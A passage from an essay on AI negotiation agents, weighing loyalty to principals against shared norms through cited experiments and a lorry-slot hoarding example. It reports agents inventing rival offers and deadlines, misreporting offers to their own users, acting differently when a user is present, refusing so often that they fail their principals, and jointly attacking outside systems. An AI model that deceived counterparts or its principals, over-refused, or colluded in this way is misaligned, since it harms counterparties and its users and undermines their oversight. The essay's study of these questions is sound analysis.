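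But in a 2025 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, cited by Ao and Wu, people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a broad goal than when they had to specify each action. A retailer's prompt usually states a broad goal, so delegation to language models may be less benign than the studies with simple agents suggest.

### Do agents put their users ahead of shared norms?

Experiments in which agents bargain for different users have mostly found too little loyalty. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a buyer's agent negotiated with a seller's agent over one product. A score of 1 meant the buyer had captured all the available gain, and 0 meant the seller had. All four models tested as buyers scored at or near 0. Telling them to fight for their user raised scores by at most 0.12, the increase for GPT-5.4. The agents were poor at bargaining rather than following a fairness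 norm, since an even split would have scored 0.5.

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents closed 186 deals in the market whose trades the company honoured. Some employees had asked for friendly bargaining, and others for low offers and hard negotiation. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices.

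The model mattered more. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market, two of which mixed Claude Opus 4.5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Among items that sold at least twice across the four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a median price of $12. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair. The traders were colleagues with little at stake, so rival firms might behave very differently.

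The closest test of how agents weigh loyalty to a user against a norm is Pan, Lyu and colleagues' *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, with and without a simulated user whom one agent could consult. With a user present, that agent's side earned 13.7% more, and the rate of misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. The misconduct included false statements about earlier offers and invented deadlines or rival buyers. In 14.3% of negotiations, agents also misled or pressured their own users, for example by misreporting an offer.

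Loyalty doesn't explain this behaviour well, because misconduct wasn't associated with higher earnings and persisted when the user sent only neutral stock messages, although the extra earnings then disappeared. Part of the effect may come from the set-up, since an agent with a user had to ask for information that other agents found in their prompts, and had more conversations to keep track of. Whatever the cause, an agent that seems honest when tested alone may be less honest once its user joins in.

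Agents can also be so protective of their principals that they become useless to them. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 models a principal's secrets and had them talk to someone who wanted those secrets. Nine usually protected the secrets and still did what their principals asked. Three refused so often that they failed their principals in more than half of the cases. The training and prompting methods that Li and Shi tried could reduce leaks only by increasing refusals, or the reverse. If the shippers' association asked members to share forecasts, an agent that refused automatically would break the norm even when its principal was willing to comply.

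None of these experiments gave agents a stated norm that would cost their users money. Testing this becomes more urgent as developers make agents tougher. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* trains small models not to disclose too much or settle for bad deals, and *Loyal Agents* (2026) offers 10,298 examples for testing whether agents protect their principals' interests. If the same training made an agent treat every concession as a failure, it could also remove the agent's restraint.

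### May an agent accept less because a norm asks it to?

A human buyer owes the retailer duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, and Microsoft argues that AI agents should ultimately meet similar standards. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, a person who delegates a negotiation hands over private information, a stake in the result and the authority to bind them. An agent gives away its principal's money if it gives up slots because of a norm the principal has never heard of.

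An agent's duty of loyalty to its principal has limits, however. No firm has a right to have its agent lie for it, so an agent that refuses to invent a rival offer doesn't deprive the firm of anything it was entitled to. Restraint in booking is harder to justify this way if the haulier's terms allow extra bookings, because the firm could make them itself. The agent should have its principal's consent to follow a norm of that sort.

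A retailer might consent because it expects other members to hold back in return, or because it wants to keep the haulier's goodwill. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) observes that human traders follow fairness norms that reduce the total gains from trade but may help maintain trust and reciprocity. An agent that ignored those norms might get the retailer a better deal this week but make next year's contract harder to get.

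The public doesn't seem to think that delegation excuses a selfish choice. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in total in Britain and the United States. In one, participants judged how appropriate it was to split £10 in various ways when the other person had no say, and rated offers from a language model acting for someone as less appropriate than the same offers from a person. In the other, participants found it more acceptable to reject a language model's offer than a person's.

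People who approve of a norm may not buy an agent that follows it. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a study in which people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save more lives, but didn't want to own such a car. A retailer might likewise approve of restraint for the industry and still look for an agent that hoards.

Principals need to be told about the norm because they probably won't discover it from the results. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker model got worse deals without noticing, and some of Pan and colleagues' agents misreported the negotiations. The retailer should see the norm before it chooses the agent. Afterwards, it should get a record of the bookings that the norm changed and roughly what they cost.

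Disclosing the cost makes the dilemma harder, since a retailer that learns it gave up 5 last week may turn the norm off. Hiding the cost could keep cooperation going for longer, but it would mean spending the money of firms that might have refused. If those firms found out, they would have good reason to distrust every other norm in the agent.

### Who writes the norm, and who pays for the cooperation?

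A norm that sounds neutral can still favour whoever wrote it. Suppose the haulier asks customers to keep their bookings within a forecast based on last year's shipments. Established retailers keep their share, while a new firm has no history and gets almost nothing. The haulier also benefits because its lorries leave fuller. These effects don't make the norm wrong, but the new firm should be able to find out who wrote it, see what it loses as a result and propose another way to forecast.

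Developers need even more scrutiny because the norms they set affect firms that never agreed to them. Hintze and Adami imagine a carmaker that programs its self-driving cars to let other drivers merge, which the law doesn't require. The company could also make its cars more courteous to cars of its own brand. Every car would still obey the law, but drivers of other brands would wait longer. A developer could similarly favour agents that run on its own model in the queue for lorry slots.

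Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. When two retailers' agents refrain from hoarding, no outsider is harmed. If the same agents agree not to bid against each other for slots, the haulier earns less, and if they divide up products as the firms in the Cournot market did, shoppers pay more. In each case an agent gives up a chance to take business from its partner, so a test that measures only how well partners treat each other can't distinguish these cases. Tewolde argues that evaluators must also ask who benefits and who is harmed.

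Agents have already cooperated in harmful ways outside simulated markets. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) draws on an August 2026 account in which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, describes agents that jointly attacked outside systems.

### Rules that need no goodwill, or norms for the gaps?

Tewolde argues for mechanisms on the grounds that good ones can work even if every retailer sends a maximiser. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that when agent properties are profitable and hard to regulate, the main question may be how to limit the risks once agents with those properties are in use. Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards" that would list a mechanism's requirements, its guarantees and the safety failures testers have observed.

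This approach is convincing for hoarding, which leaves a record that the haulier can act on. The case for norms is stronger where contracts can't cover the conduct, such as careful packing. Norms of fairness already govern some of this conduct among people. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), humans consistently proposed fair trades with no explicit incentive to do so. The paper warns that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents could undermine those norms, and that people may become more aggressive once they learn that some models concede easily. A market designed only for maximisers might therefore lose goodwill that its designers hadn't realised it relied on.

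Rules can also make norms cheaper to follow. Suppose the haulier catches some hoarders, so that an agent expects to pay 4 each time it hoards against a modest partner. A maximiser will still hoard, because it gets 6 instead of 5 by doing so. But a retailer that sends an unconditional norm follower now gives up only 1, whatever its rival sends. It gets 5 instead of 6 against another follower, and 2 instead of 3 against a maximiser. Many firms might pay 1 a week for a good reputation with their haulier, though few would pay 5.
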